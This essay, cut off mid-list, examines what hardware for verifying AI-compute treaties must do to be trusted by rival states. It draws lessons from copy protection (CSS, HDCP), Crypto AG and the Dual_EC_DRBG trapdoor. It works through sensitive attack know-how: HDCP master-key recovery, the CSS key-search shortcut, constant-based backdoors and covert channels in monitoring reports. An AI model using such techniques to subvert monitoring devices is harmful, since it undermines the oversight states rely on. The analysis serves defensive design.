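# Verification hardware that rival states can both trust, and why copy protection is a poor guide to it

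## What must a checking device do before two rival states can both trust it?

States that agree to limit artificial intelligence would need a way to check on one another. The largest AI models take thousands of specialised chips running for months, so the chips are a natural thing to monitor. Researchers have proposed devices that attach to AI chips or sit on the cables between them, and measuring functions inside the chips. A function built into or around a chip that reports or limits how its owner uses it is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. The closest commercial equivalent is copy protection, but a company that sells a locked product never has to prove to the customer what the lock does. A treaty device has to satisfy both the inspecting state and the inspected state, and each will suspect the other of rigging it.

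Suppose states A and B agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. A has a data centre with 50,000 AI chips. A sealed box on its cables adds up the computation used in each training run and sends B a one-line report each week on whether every run stayed under the limit. The same kind of box in B's data centre reports to A.

For the box in A's building, A is the host, the party whose facility, chips or weapons are being checked. B is the inspector, the party that wants proof that the host is complying. AI papers often call them the "prover" and the "verifier". The agreement is reciprocal, so each state has both roles.

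### What B fears and what A fears

The device sits in A's building day and night, among A's staff. A could swap it for a replica that always reports compliance, alter its software, or run a cable that bypasses it. A could also have sabotaged it years earlier, because states under verification may help design and manufacture the mechanism, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Such a state might steer the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack, or plant a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture.

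A has more to worry about than B does. To measure training, the box needs some view of what the chips are doing, which is among A's most valuable secrets. B might have designed the box to leak those secrets through a covert channel, which hides information in a link meant to carry something else. Suppose the weekly report also gave the total computation, to more digits than anyone needs. Software in the box could encode a message in the spare digits. At ten hidden bits a week, it could send B a 256-bit encryption key in half a year, and B could then use the key to decrypt any files its spies had already copied.

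A also has to guard against sabotage by B. Petrie and Aarne describe a hidden function that disrupts the chips on a signal or a timer, and a subtler one that introduces unpredictable errors and slows A's research without A knowing why. They compare it to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. By installing the device, A could give B a weapon for stopping A's data centre during a crisis.

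B may also accuse A of a breach it did not commit. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. B cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If B treats every fault as a breach, false alarms will soon end the agreement, but if B lets faults pass, A can excuse real cheating as a fault. Engineering cannot fully remove this dilemma. Cankaya's answer is partly procedural, and involves testing the system for its typical faults beforehand and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

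### Authentication and certification

Nuclear arms controllers faced the same worries long ago and have a term for each side's remedy. Authentication is how the inspector checks that equipment is genuine and its reports are true. Certification is how the host checks that equipment is safe and leaks no secrets. American laboratories use these terms consistently. For example, *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015), presented at a joint meeting in Beijing, gives much the same definitions.

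The word "authentication" causes confusion. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, note that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies it to the validity of data, while Americans apply it to the equipment. Computer scientists' usage is closer to the agency's, since they use "message authentication" to mean proof that a message came from a particular sender and that nobody changed it on the way. B could have perfect message authentication and still receive false reports if someone had built the box to cheat.

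In principle, authentication and certification have nearly the same requirements. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* reduces both to testing whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) sets out design principles for each process and finds the two lists remarkably similar. Both sides want simple, modular, fully documented equipment, and neither will accept a "black box" from the other, meaning any part it does not fully understand.

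B cannot establish the "nothing else" half of the test by trying the box out. As Tolk (2007) explains in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a "hidden switch" can make equipment perform correctly in every test and give altered results in actual use. So B will want to open the box, copy its software and examine its chips under a microscope. But once B's engineers have had the box to themselves, A has to wonder what they left inside. If A then inspects it again alone, B will have the same worry about A's engineers.

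According to MacArthur and colleagues, the conflict is that both parties will want the final access to the equipment. By Brotz's rule of thumb, equipment counts as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if it was bought off the shelf. If B builds a box and A keeps it in a cupboard overnight, B must treat it as supplied by A.

Kouzes and colleagues call for authenticating the device again after any repair or upgrade, and AI hardware breaks down often. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. If the seal goes around the chips as well as the box, many repairs would require breaking it.

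To get around this problem, the two states can develop the equipment together, build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and take apart. But after reviewing about three decades of work, Tolk and Benz (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, still called it a challenge to give both parties the same assurance at the same time.

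The two sides also need different amounts of assurance. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host wants total confidence, while the inspector accepts "appropriate" confidence. Much of this difference comes from the number of devices each side would have to compromise. To break a limit on training, A might have to tamper with thousands of devices without any inspection catching it, whereas B may need to compromise only one to steal a model. MacArthur and colleagues argue that taking turns as host and inspector, and giving each state a veto over the design, offsets this imbalance.

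### Five requirements

A box that both states could accept would have to meet these conditions:

1. Its reports are true.
2. It sends out nothing except the agreed report.
3. Neither state can control it alone.
4. Its software and rules change only with the consent of both.
5. A third state can check the evidence.

Most designs rely on cryptography for truthful reports. A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file is altered. The box can use both for attestation, which means signing a statement that gives its identity and a hash of the software it runs. B compares that hash with the hash of the software that both states approved. But the statement comes from the device under suspicion, and a hardware Trojan beneath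 the software could sign a false one.

Physical protection has to cover what cryptography cannot. Tamper-evident features reveal interference, as with a seal that nobody can open and close again unnoticed. Tamper-response features disable the device when someone interferes with it. In the design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a break-in wipes the secret signing key so that the intruder cannot use it to sign false reports. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough where B only has to find out about cheating. Tamper response becomes necessary if A is making promises about the future, since A could otherwise remove the device and carry on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that tamper evidence does not prevent anything by itself, because somebody has to act on the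 discovery.

How true is true enough? Kouzes and colleagues accept that confidence approaches 100% and never gets there, however much the parties spend. Cankaya borrows a standard from cryptography for an opponent who wants to cheat without being caught. Cheating stops paying when

*chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.*

If state A values a secret training run at 10 units and would lose 50 if exposed, state B needs a better than one-in-five chance of detecting the run to deter A. This threshold is hard to set in practice because nobody knows either value.

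The ban on extra output is A's version of the same demand, and it covers more than the text of the report. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, list places to hide a message on an ordinary network link, including the padding that fills out short packets, the timing between packets and the polarisation of the light in an optical fibre. Their design has to close such channels in both directions, since A could use them to smuggle the results of undeclared work past the box. A short report leaves less room to hide a message. B needs only "This model used less than X operations", and the exact figure would reveal more than that. In arms control, equipment that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result is called an information barrier. Even a yes-or-no report leaks a little, because a rigged box can send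 one bit by breaking down on purpose. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

To prevent control by one side, designers have to block incoming signals as carefully as outgoing ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping monitoring devices off the internet, partly so that the inspector cannot easily send a message to many of them at once. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would separate the tamper response from the processor that does the checking, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. A must not have an off switch either, but B can guard against this more easily, because if A silences the box, the weekly report will not arrive and B will know something is wrong.

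The device needs a rule for consent to software updates, and that rule is hard to write. The device will need security fixes, but a state that could install new software alone would control it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the device accept an update only if *k* out of *n* authorised parties have signed it. With two states and *k* = *n* = 2, each can block any update, including repairs the other urgently needs. With five states and *k* = 3, any three can impose a rule on the other two without their consent.

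The same proposal lets the device stop the chip if no update arrives for, say, three months, so that nobody runs old and vulnerable software. If either state can veto updates, this creates a worse problem, because B can shut down A's data centre by refusing to sign any, and meeting the fourth requirement then violates the third. The 2024 proposal would avoid this by letting every chip fall back to a minimal version that all parties permanently approved at the start. That seems necessary, though A could then escape any later, stricter rule by falling back on purpose.

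If B accuses A and wants a third state, C, to join in sanctions, C must judge the evidence without having witnessed the check. Signed reports help, because C can check them with the public key and needs no secrets from anyone. If A and B shared a secret key instead, either could have forged the record, and C could not tell which. C also needs grounds for believing that the box measured correctly, so it must be able to examine the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that if two blocs each supply parts that check the other's, outside countries could trust the result so long as they trust the blocs not to collude.

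### Which things stay secret

These requirements favour an open design, one whose specifications, logic and code anyone may examine, including the rival states. The design can be open while the box's signing key stays secret, because the key is a long random number, different in every box, and reading the design doesn't help anyone guess it. Ideally the box generates the key internally and nobody ever sees it. With a copy of the key, A could sign false reports of compliance, and B could sign false reports of violations by A.

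Also keeping the design secret would probably add little safety. Aarne and Petrie argue this about the oversight of chip production, and their reasoning applies here too. The main attackers are the participating states themselves, which will presumably know how the system works anyway, so secrecy would mostly shut out independent experts who might find its flaws. Disclosing the box's design also need not expose A's AI models, which aren't part of it.

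### Where one side's trust is enough

Many uses of chip security do not require rivals to trust the same device. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. If it required exported chips to confirm their location, only the United States would have to trust the result. A buyer who resented the mechanism could decline to buy the chip. The device would be unilaterally trusted, meaning that only the party supplying it has to trust it. A box like the one in A's data centre is meant to be mutually trusted, so the host and the inspector must both trust the same device.

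Domestic regulation is also easier because a government can often rely on a go-between that both it and the AI developer accept. Petrie and Aarne give cloud providers as an example. Two rival powers may have no such go-between, and the mutually trusted device is meant to fill that gap. Some treaties have worked without a go-between or a shared device. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recalls that under certain arms agreements the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's weapons with their own satellites, and presumably spies, so neither had to vouch for its equipment to the other.

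The distinction matters because the one-sided uses will probably come first. Aarne and Petrie expect that early mechanisms may be improvised for particular chips and may not aim at full international trust. They doubt that states would accept such a system for long, because worries about possible attacks on it would grow.

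## How did copy protection work, and who had to trust it?

Copy protection, like the box in state A's data centre, is always in the hands of the party it restrains. The film studios faced this problem in the mid-1990s, when they were about to sell high-quality digital films on DVD to people who owned computers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum & Order* (2009), from a lawsuit between the software company RealNetworks and the DVD industry, gives the history. The studios feared copying, while electronics and computer makers wanted a remedy that added little to the cost of their products. Two manufacturers, Matsushita and Toshiba, supplied the Content Scramble System (CSS). From 1999 an industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), licensed it to everyone else. Its board had five directors from film companies, three from electronics, three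 from computing and one at large, with no seat reserved for the people who would buy the players.

A company that wanted to build a DVD player had to sign a standard contract, with no room to negotiate, before it could see the technical specifications. The DVD Copy Control Association's *CSS License Agreement* is mostly about secrecy. Makers had to keep the cipher and its keys in a locked safe or an encrypted store and log each visit. They could show the keys to only three employees per product category unless they notified the association first, and they promised not to reverse-engineer the system. The association could change the specifications later, normally with 18 months' notice, or about 60 days in an emergency. Film companies could sue a maker that broke the terms. The association supplied everything "as is", without warranting that it worked.

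Licences like this usually come with robustness rules, which specify how well a product must resist an owner who tries to extract its keys or the unscrambled film. Separate compliance rules state what the product may do with the film, such as which outputs it may use. AACS LA (2022), which licenses the protection on Blu-ray discs, refers to both sets of rules in its contract with manufacturers.

The makers made all these promises to the studios. Buyers got a sealed player and no account of what it did inside, and probably few minded, since the worst they expected was a disc that wouldn't play. In the terms used for treaty equipment, the player was unilaterally trusted, because only the studios needed assurance.

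### CSS: a secret cipher, and a weak one

*Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes how a player unlocked a disc. Each disc had its own disc key and carried 409 encrypted copies of it, each locked with a different player key. Every player held a few player keys and used one to unlock the disc key, which unlocked a title key, which unscrambled the film. Makers sold millions of players but had only 409 player keys, so many players had to share each key. If a key was stolen, the studios could in principle leave the copy locked with that key off new discs, but honest owners whose players relied on it would then have been unable to play those discs.

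The keys were 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) was baffled by such short keys, pointing out that intelligence agencies had no reason to care about encrypted films. Stevenson attributes the key length to American export rules, which were meant to keep exported encryption breakable.

The cipher's design also let an attacker find the 40-bit key in at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 guesses, where a search of every key would take up to 2⁴⁰. The cipher ran two simple number generators, one started by 16 bits of the key and the other by the remaining 24, and added their outputs. An attacker who knows six bytes of the combined output can guess the 16 bits, run that generator for three bytes, and subtract the result from the first three known bytes. The difference is the other generator's output, which reveals its state.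 The attacker then runs both generators for three more bytes to check the guess.

An extra layer of scrambling protected the disc key, but Stevenson could get around it in about 2²⁵ (34 million) steps. His program did this in under 18 seconds on a 450 MHz home computer. It needed only a check value that every disc carried, so an attacker could do without the player keys guarded by the locked safes and the three named employees.

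By then CSS had already been broken. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which unscrambled DVDs, appeared on the internet. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* credits it to Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old, and says the motive was the lack of a DVD player for Linux. The association had refused licences to Linux developers because their published source code would have revealed the cipher. The only way to write a player was therefore to work out the cipher, which gave capable programmers a reason to attack it.

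Stevenson's attack started from source code that someone had posted anonymously, and he concluded that security through obscurity is unworkable. CSS alone can't prove that, because it was both secret and badly designed, and either fault might have been enough to make it fail.

### HDCP: a published design with secret keys

The two faults are easier to tell apart in a later system, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Intel's specification, *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), was public, but the devices' keys and the method a central authority used to generate them were secret.

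The authority gave each device 40 secret numbers and a public list naming 20 of the 40 positions. When a player and a screen connected, they swapped lists, and each added up its own secret numbers at the positions on the other's list. Both got the same total, which they used as their shared key.

Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, a 2006 post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, shrinks the scheme to four numbers per device:

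| Device | Public positions | Secret numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 and 2 | 26, 19, 12, 7 |
| Bob | 2 and 4 | 13, 13, 22, 5 |
| Charlie | 1 and 3 | 22, 16, 5, 19 |
| Diane | 2 and 3 | 10, 21, 11, 14 |

Alice adds her numbers at Bob's positions and gets 19 + 7 = 26. Bob adds his at Alice's positions and gets 13 + 13 = 26.

The totals match because the authority builds every device's numbers from one secret square table, the master secret, which reads the same across as down. Each device receives the sum of the rows at its public positions. Alice has row 1 plus row 2, Charlie has row 1 plus row 3, and Diane has row 2 plus row 3. Anyone who extracts the numbers from those three devices can therefore compute

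*Alice + Charlie − Diane = 2 × row 1*

which comes to (38, 14, 6, 12), so row 1 is (19, 7, 3, 6). Taking row 1 away from Alice's numbers leaves row 2, which is (7, 12, 9, 1), and taking it away from Charlie's leaves row 3, (3, 9, 2, 13). Bob's numbers minus row 2 give row 4, (6, 1, 13, 4). The attacker now has the whole master secret. If a fifth device announces positions 1 and 4, its secret numbers must be row 1 plus row 4, or (25, 8, 16, 10), and the attacker knows them without ever having touched it.

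The real table is 40 by 40, so the attack takes about 40 devices. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001), in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, found that 40 randomly chosen devices have a 30% chance of being different enough from one another to reveal the entire secret, and 50 have a 99.9% chance. The calculation then takes seconds on a desktop computer. They also proved that the attack works however the authority generates its keys, so hiding that method, the only hidden part of the design, gave no protection.

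An attacker could get the 40 keys by prising devices open or by becoming a licensed manufacturer, since the authority sold manufacturers 10,000 keys for $16,000. HDCP had a blacklist for stolen keys, but someone with the master secret could defeat it by making new keys or by building a device that answered each player with the player's own public list. The licence also let the authority blacklist a key at the request of the US National Security Agency, which would worry a rival government even though few television buyers would have cared.

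Crosby and colleagues blame the weak mathematics on a limit of 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip. To fit everything within that limit, the designers invented their own algorithm. By the paper's estimate, a secure version built from standard parts would have needed fewer than 30,000 gates.

The industry kept the flawed version. Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* noted in 2006 that the flaw had been public for five years without changing Hollywood's plans. In September 2010 someone posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. According to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, the company was still investigating how anyone had got the key, so the leak may or may not have come from the 40-device attack.

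The leak ended HDCP's security, but Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* expected it to have hardly any practical effect. It said mainstream manufacturers would keep buying licences, because HDCP had mattered less as security than as a way of shaping the electronics market. Companies had also kept buying CSS licences after CSS was broken. RealNetworks paid about $30,000 for one in 2007, eight years after DeCSS, and the district court counted more than 300 licensed companies. Broken copy protection could still serve the studios commercially, so they had little reason to pay for a better system.

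### What the law did to inspection

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law of 1998, forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or distributing tools for doing so. It exempts encryption researchers, who must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, and security testers, who need authorisation from the computer's owner or operator. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant further temporary exemptions. Since 2015 these have included one for good-faith security research, but it doesn't cover distributing tools.

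At first, the DMCA kept some of the best-qualified people from analyzing copy protection. Crosby and colleagues report that the cryptographer Niels Ferguson found weaknesses in HDCP and did not publish them because of the law. Crosby wrote that he did "not expect to analyze any more such schemes" while the law remained unchanged. When the cryptographer Matthew Green began analyzing HDCP's successor in *Reposted: A Cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012), he could find no serious earlier review of it. Outside analysis of that version then led to a revised specification, so researchers could evidently still improve these systems when they risked analyzing them.

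### When buyers looked inside

In 2005 some buyers examined the copy-protection software on their music CDs. Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, had been selling CDs with programs from two small suppliers. XCP was on more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax was on over 20 million. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Halderman and Felten (2006) analyzed both programs and remarked that such research seems to need a team of lawyers.

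When a customer put one of these discs into a Windows computer, an installer ran. The software it installed garbled the sound whenever an unapproved program tried to read a protected disc. XCP also installed a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence. Mark Russinovich, a programmer who had co-written a rootkit detector, found the rootkit on one of his own machines while testing the detector, and announced the discovery on 31 October.

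The rootkit hid any file whose name began with a certain prefix, and at least two malicious programs soon exploited this. MediaMax copied itself onto the computer before showing the licence agreement, and stayed there even if the customer declined. Both copy-protection programs reported to a remote server which album the customer was playing, although the suppliers had said they did not. After the outcry, Sony BMG offered uninstallers, but these turned out to let any malicious website run code on the customer's computer. The company recalled the XCP discs and faced class-action lawsuits.

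The discs played music normally, so a customer who tested only playback would have found nothing wrong. Sony BMG may not have understood what it was selling either. Halderman and Felten argue that the suppliers were more willing than Sony BMG to take security risks because they were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and that Sony BMG probably knew too little about the technology to stop them. So even the rights holder, the only party the system was meant to reassure, had relied on something it hadn't properly examined.

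### What carries over to a treaty device

None of these systems was designed for rivals who must both consent, so applying their history to a treaty takes some inference. The advice that transfers most directly is that two states should use standard algorithms that cryptographers everywhere have tried to break for years. The tight limit on logic gates that crippled HDCP would not constrain an AI chip with billions of transistors. Political pressure is harder to rule out. The 40-bit limit in CSS came from a government that wanted to be able to break other people's encryption, and a state negotiating a shared device might ask for a similar weakness and describe it as a compromise.

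A verification system should also avoid a master secret like HDCP's, because whoever holds it can impersonate every device. The studios were content to leave HDCP's with a licensing authority, but neither A nor B could leave one with the other, or with a company under the other's laws. If every box instead has its own random key, a thief who extracts one learns nothing about the rest.

The record on secrecy is less one-sided than Stevenson's verdict suggests. It supports Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. MediaMax, for instance, recognised its own discs by an inaudible mark with a complicated, unpublished design. Halderman and Felten compared three releases of the same album, only one of which had the mark, and learned enough to remove or forge it. They note that a digital signature would have prevented forgery without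 a secret design. But HDCP's designers did publish the design, outsiders found the fatal flaw by 2001, and the product shipped anyway. Openness helped little because the people who found the flaw had no power over the people who could fix it. A and B would have that power, since either could refuse to install the box.

The studios' worst problem, having keys in millions of homes, applies only partly to verification hardware. Halderman and Felten point out that one person who makes an unprotected copy of a song can supply the whole world, so the music industry had to stop every attempt. B doesn't have to, and it could send inspectors to examine a sample of A's boxes, which no studio could do in its customers' homes. But A is in the studios' position when protecting its own secrets, because it cannot take back a leaked AI model.

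A would also be a far more dangerous attacker than any DVD owner, with chip laboratories and years to work. In an earlier note, Crosby listed possible repairs to HDCP and ended with the option of giving up, arguing that someone who can examine the hardware will defeat any design. Later chips keep such keys in a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the processor, which makes them harder to extract, but the owner still has the chip.

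Someone with custody of a device may also be able to return it to an earlier state. Sony BMG's software typically let customers burn three copies of an album and kept the count on the customer's own computer. Customers could save the computer's state, burn a copy, restore the saved state and have three copies left again. A box that adds up the computation in a training run would have the same weakness if A could restore an earlier total.

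The legal protections for copy protection would not work between rival states. Fear of a lawsuit kept Ferguson quiet, but it would not stop a government laboratory that believed a foreign device was spying on its data centres. More than 300 companies agreed not to reverse-engineer CSS, but a state asked by its rival to sign a similar clause would have good reason to suspect the device.

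## Why would a state reject a mechanism that a foreign vendor controls?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 AI chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into a device. Nvidia had built the H20 for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration had lifted a block on the chip's sale about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

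### What China alleged and what anyone showed

According to TRT World, the regulator gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

The first ground is true, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. But a proposal to add tracking to exported chips suggests, if anything, that the chips lacked it. The second ground is a claim about what Nvidia can do. The regulator published no test results or code to show that any H20 had a backdoor. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

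Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening. Its chief security officer, Reber, then argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that Nvidia's chips have no such functions and never should. He said hackers would eventually find any remote control built into the hardware. As an example, he cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He also rejected the comparison with "find my phone" features, because those are optional software that the user controls.

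Outsiders can't verify either the accusation or Nvidia's denial. Nvidia would presumably have issued the same denial if an American agency had ordered it to hide something. Running an H20 for a year without trouble doesn't rule out a hidden switch either, for the reason Tolk gave about arms-control equipment.

China may also have had commercial motives. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, as one would expect if China really feared spying, but it also helped Chinese chipmakers. The United States now licenses sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, and China has ordered few of them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's effort to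 build its own chips, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Some Chinese buyers want American chips anyway. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A company training a commercial model may accept a risk that its government would reject for a military one.

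### The American plan to track chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch that smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track exported chips under the bill as drafted: facility inspections, company declarations, and location signals from the chips.

The signals would locate a chip by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer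 without extracting its signing key and answering from a computer in Singapore.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking. He has no written record of this, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

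Congress is close to passing the bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

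That same week, without a law requiring it, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia announced this software openly, so it is not evidence of a secret function in the H20s of 2025. But Reber had defended Nvidia's software as something customers use with their knowledge and consent, and these customers must now consent if they want to keep buying the chips. A Chinese official who feared in 2025 that American chips would be used to monitor their owners has more reason to fear it now.

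### Crypto AG: a vendor that belonged to two spy agencies

Governments have bought rigged security equipment before. For decades Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported this in February 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

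The machines did encrypt messages. In one design, the stream of characters that scrambled the text looked random but repeated itself often enough for the US National Security Agency (NSA) to work out the pattern. A customer who ran ordinary statistical tests would have seen nothing wrong.

Most of Crypto AG's employees knew nothing about this, and some of them nearly ruined it. In the 1970s an engineer named Peter Frutiger went to Damascus to deal with complaints about the machines and apparently fixed their weaknesses. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages, and the chief executive, who knew about the arrangement, dismissed Frutiger. So the people a customer met could be honest, and the customer would have learned nothing useful by investigating them.

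Customers did become suspicious. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. Crypto AG sent an expert to Buenos Aires, who blamed an outdated voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that the main cipher machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept using them. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a company salesman who didn't know the secret either, and held him for nine months.

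The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they correctly suspected the company's Western connections, though they had no proof. A state deciding whether to install a foreign checking device in its data centres faces a similar choice, and this history gives it a reason not to wait for proof before refusing. Because Crypto AG was Swiss, the example also counts against the compromise of buying the device from a company in a neutral country.

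None of this shows that Nvidia is doing the same. Crypto AG was a small firm whose product few outsiders could study. Thousands of programmers and security researchers work on Nvidia's chips, though they see only part of the design.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a published design that could hide a trapdoor

Publishing the full design may not be enough to make a vendor's mechanism trustworthy. Crypto AG's customers might have caught the fraud if they could have studied the full design. But when an American standard for generating random numbers made its whole method public, outsiders still could not tell whether somebody had rigged it.

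Encryption keys have to be random, because an eavesdropper who can predict the output of the generator that makes them can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of recommended generators. The NSA had promoted one, Dual_EC_DRBG, which used two fixed constants called P and Q. The standard included their values but no explanation of how they were chosen.

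The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve, but ordinary powers can illustrate the same trick. In this small version, the two public constants are 5 and 10, and after every calculation the generator divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder.

1. The generator holds a secret number, called its state. Suppose the state is 18.
2. To produce an output, it raises 5 to the power of the state. 5¹⁸ leaves a remainder of 6, so the output is 6, which anyone may see.
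3. To get its next state, it raises 10 to the power of the old state. 10¹⁸ leaves a remainder of 9, so the new state is 9, which stays secret.
4. It repeats the process. The next output is the remainder of 5⁹, which is 11.

An eavesdropper who sees only the 6 should not be able to predict the 11. But suppose the designer did not pick 10 at random, and instead made it from 5 by using a secret number, 3. The sum is 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. The designer can now take the public output, 6, and cube it. 6³ is 216, which leaves a remainder of 9, and 9 is the generator's secret state. It works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

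*(5¹⁸)³ = (5³)¹⁸ = 10¹⁸*

From then on the designer can calculate every output, starting with the 11.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the 3 by trying a few possibilities. The standard's main version used numbers 256 bits long, and no known computer could recover the secret relation between P and Q. The generator left out 16 bits of each output, so the designer would have to test about 65,000 candidates, which a computer can do quickly. If the designer had picked P and Q independently at random, nobody would know the secret number, but the published constants would look the same.

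Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed out this possibility in a short conference talk in 2007. Ferguson had earlier kept quiet about the flaws in HDCP. They accused nobody, because they could show only that whoever chose the constants might have kept a key to them. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Nobody has publicly produced the secret number, so the claim that the NSA has it remains an inference, although a strong one.

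The case of Juniper, a network equipment maker, supports Reber's warning that a backdoor may end up serving somebody else. Juniper's firewalls used the Dual_EC_DRBG generator with the company's own value of Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that value in Juniper's source code, which was enough to give them a backdoor because of how the generator works. Anyone who knew the secret behind the new Q could have decrypted traffic that customers thought was private. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code.

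Two states could guard against this trick by refusing any constant with an unexplained origin. For example, they could derive each constant by hashing a phrase they had agreed on, or each state could contribute half of the random input. These precautions take little effort, but each state has to know to ask for them and have cryptographers good enough to notice when a constant needs explaining.

### Who vouches for the chip?

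The AI chips on sale today already contain much of what a checking device would need. Many processors, including Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, have a trusted execution environment, which shields programs as well as keys from the machine's owner. Cloud customers use it to confirm that a rented machine is running the software they asked for, without trusting the cloud company. The confirmation is an attestation, and it depends on a chain of signatures:

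1. At the factory, the vendor gives each chip its own secret device key. The vendor also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Its authority for doing so comes from a root key, which it guards closely.
2. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
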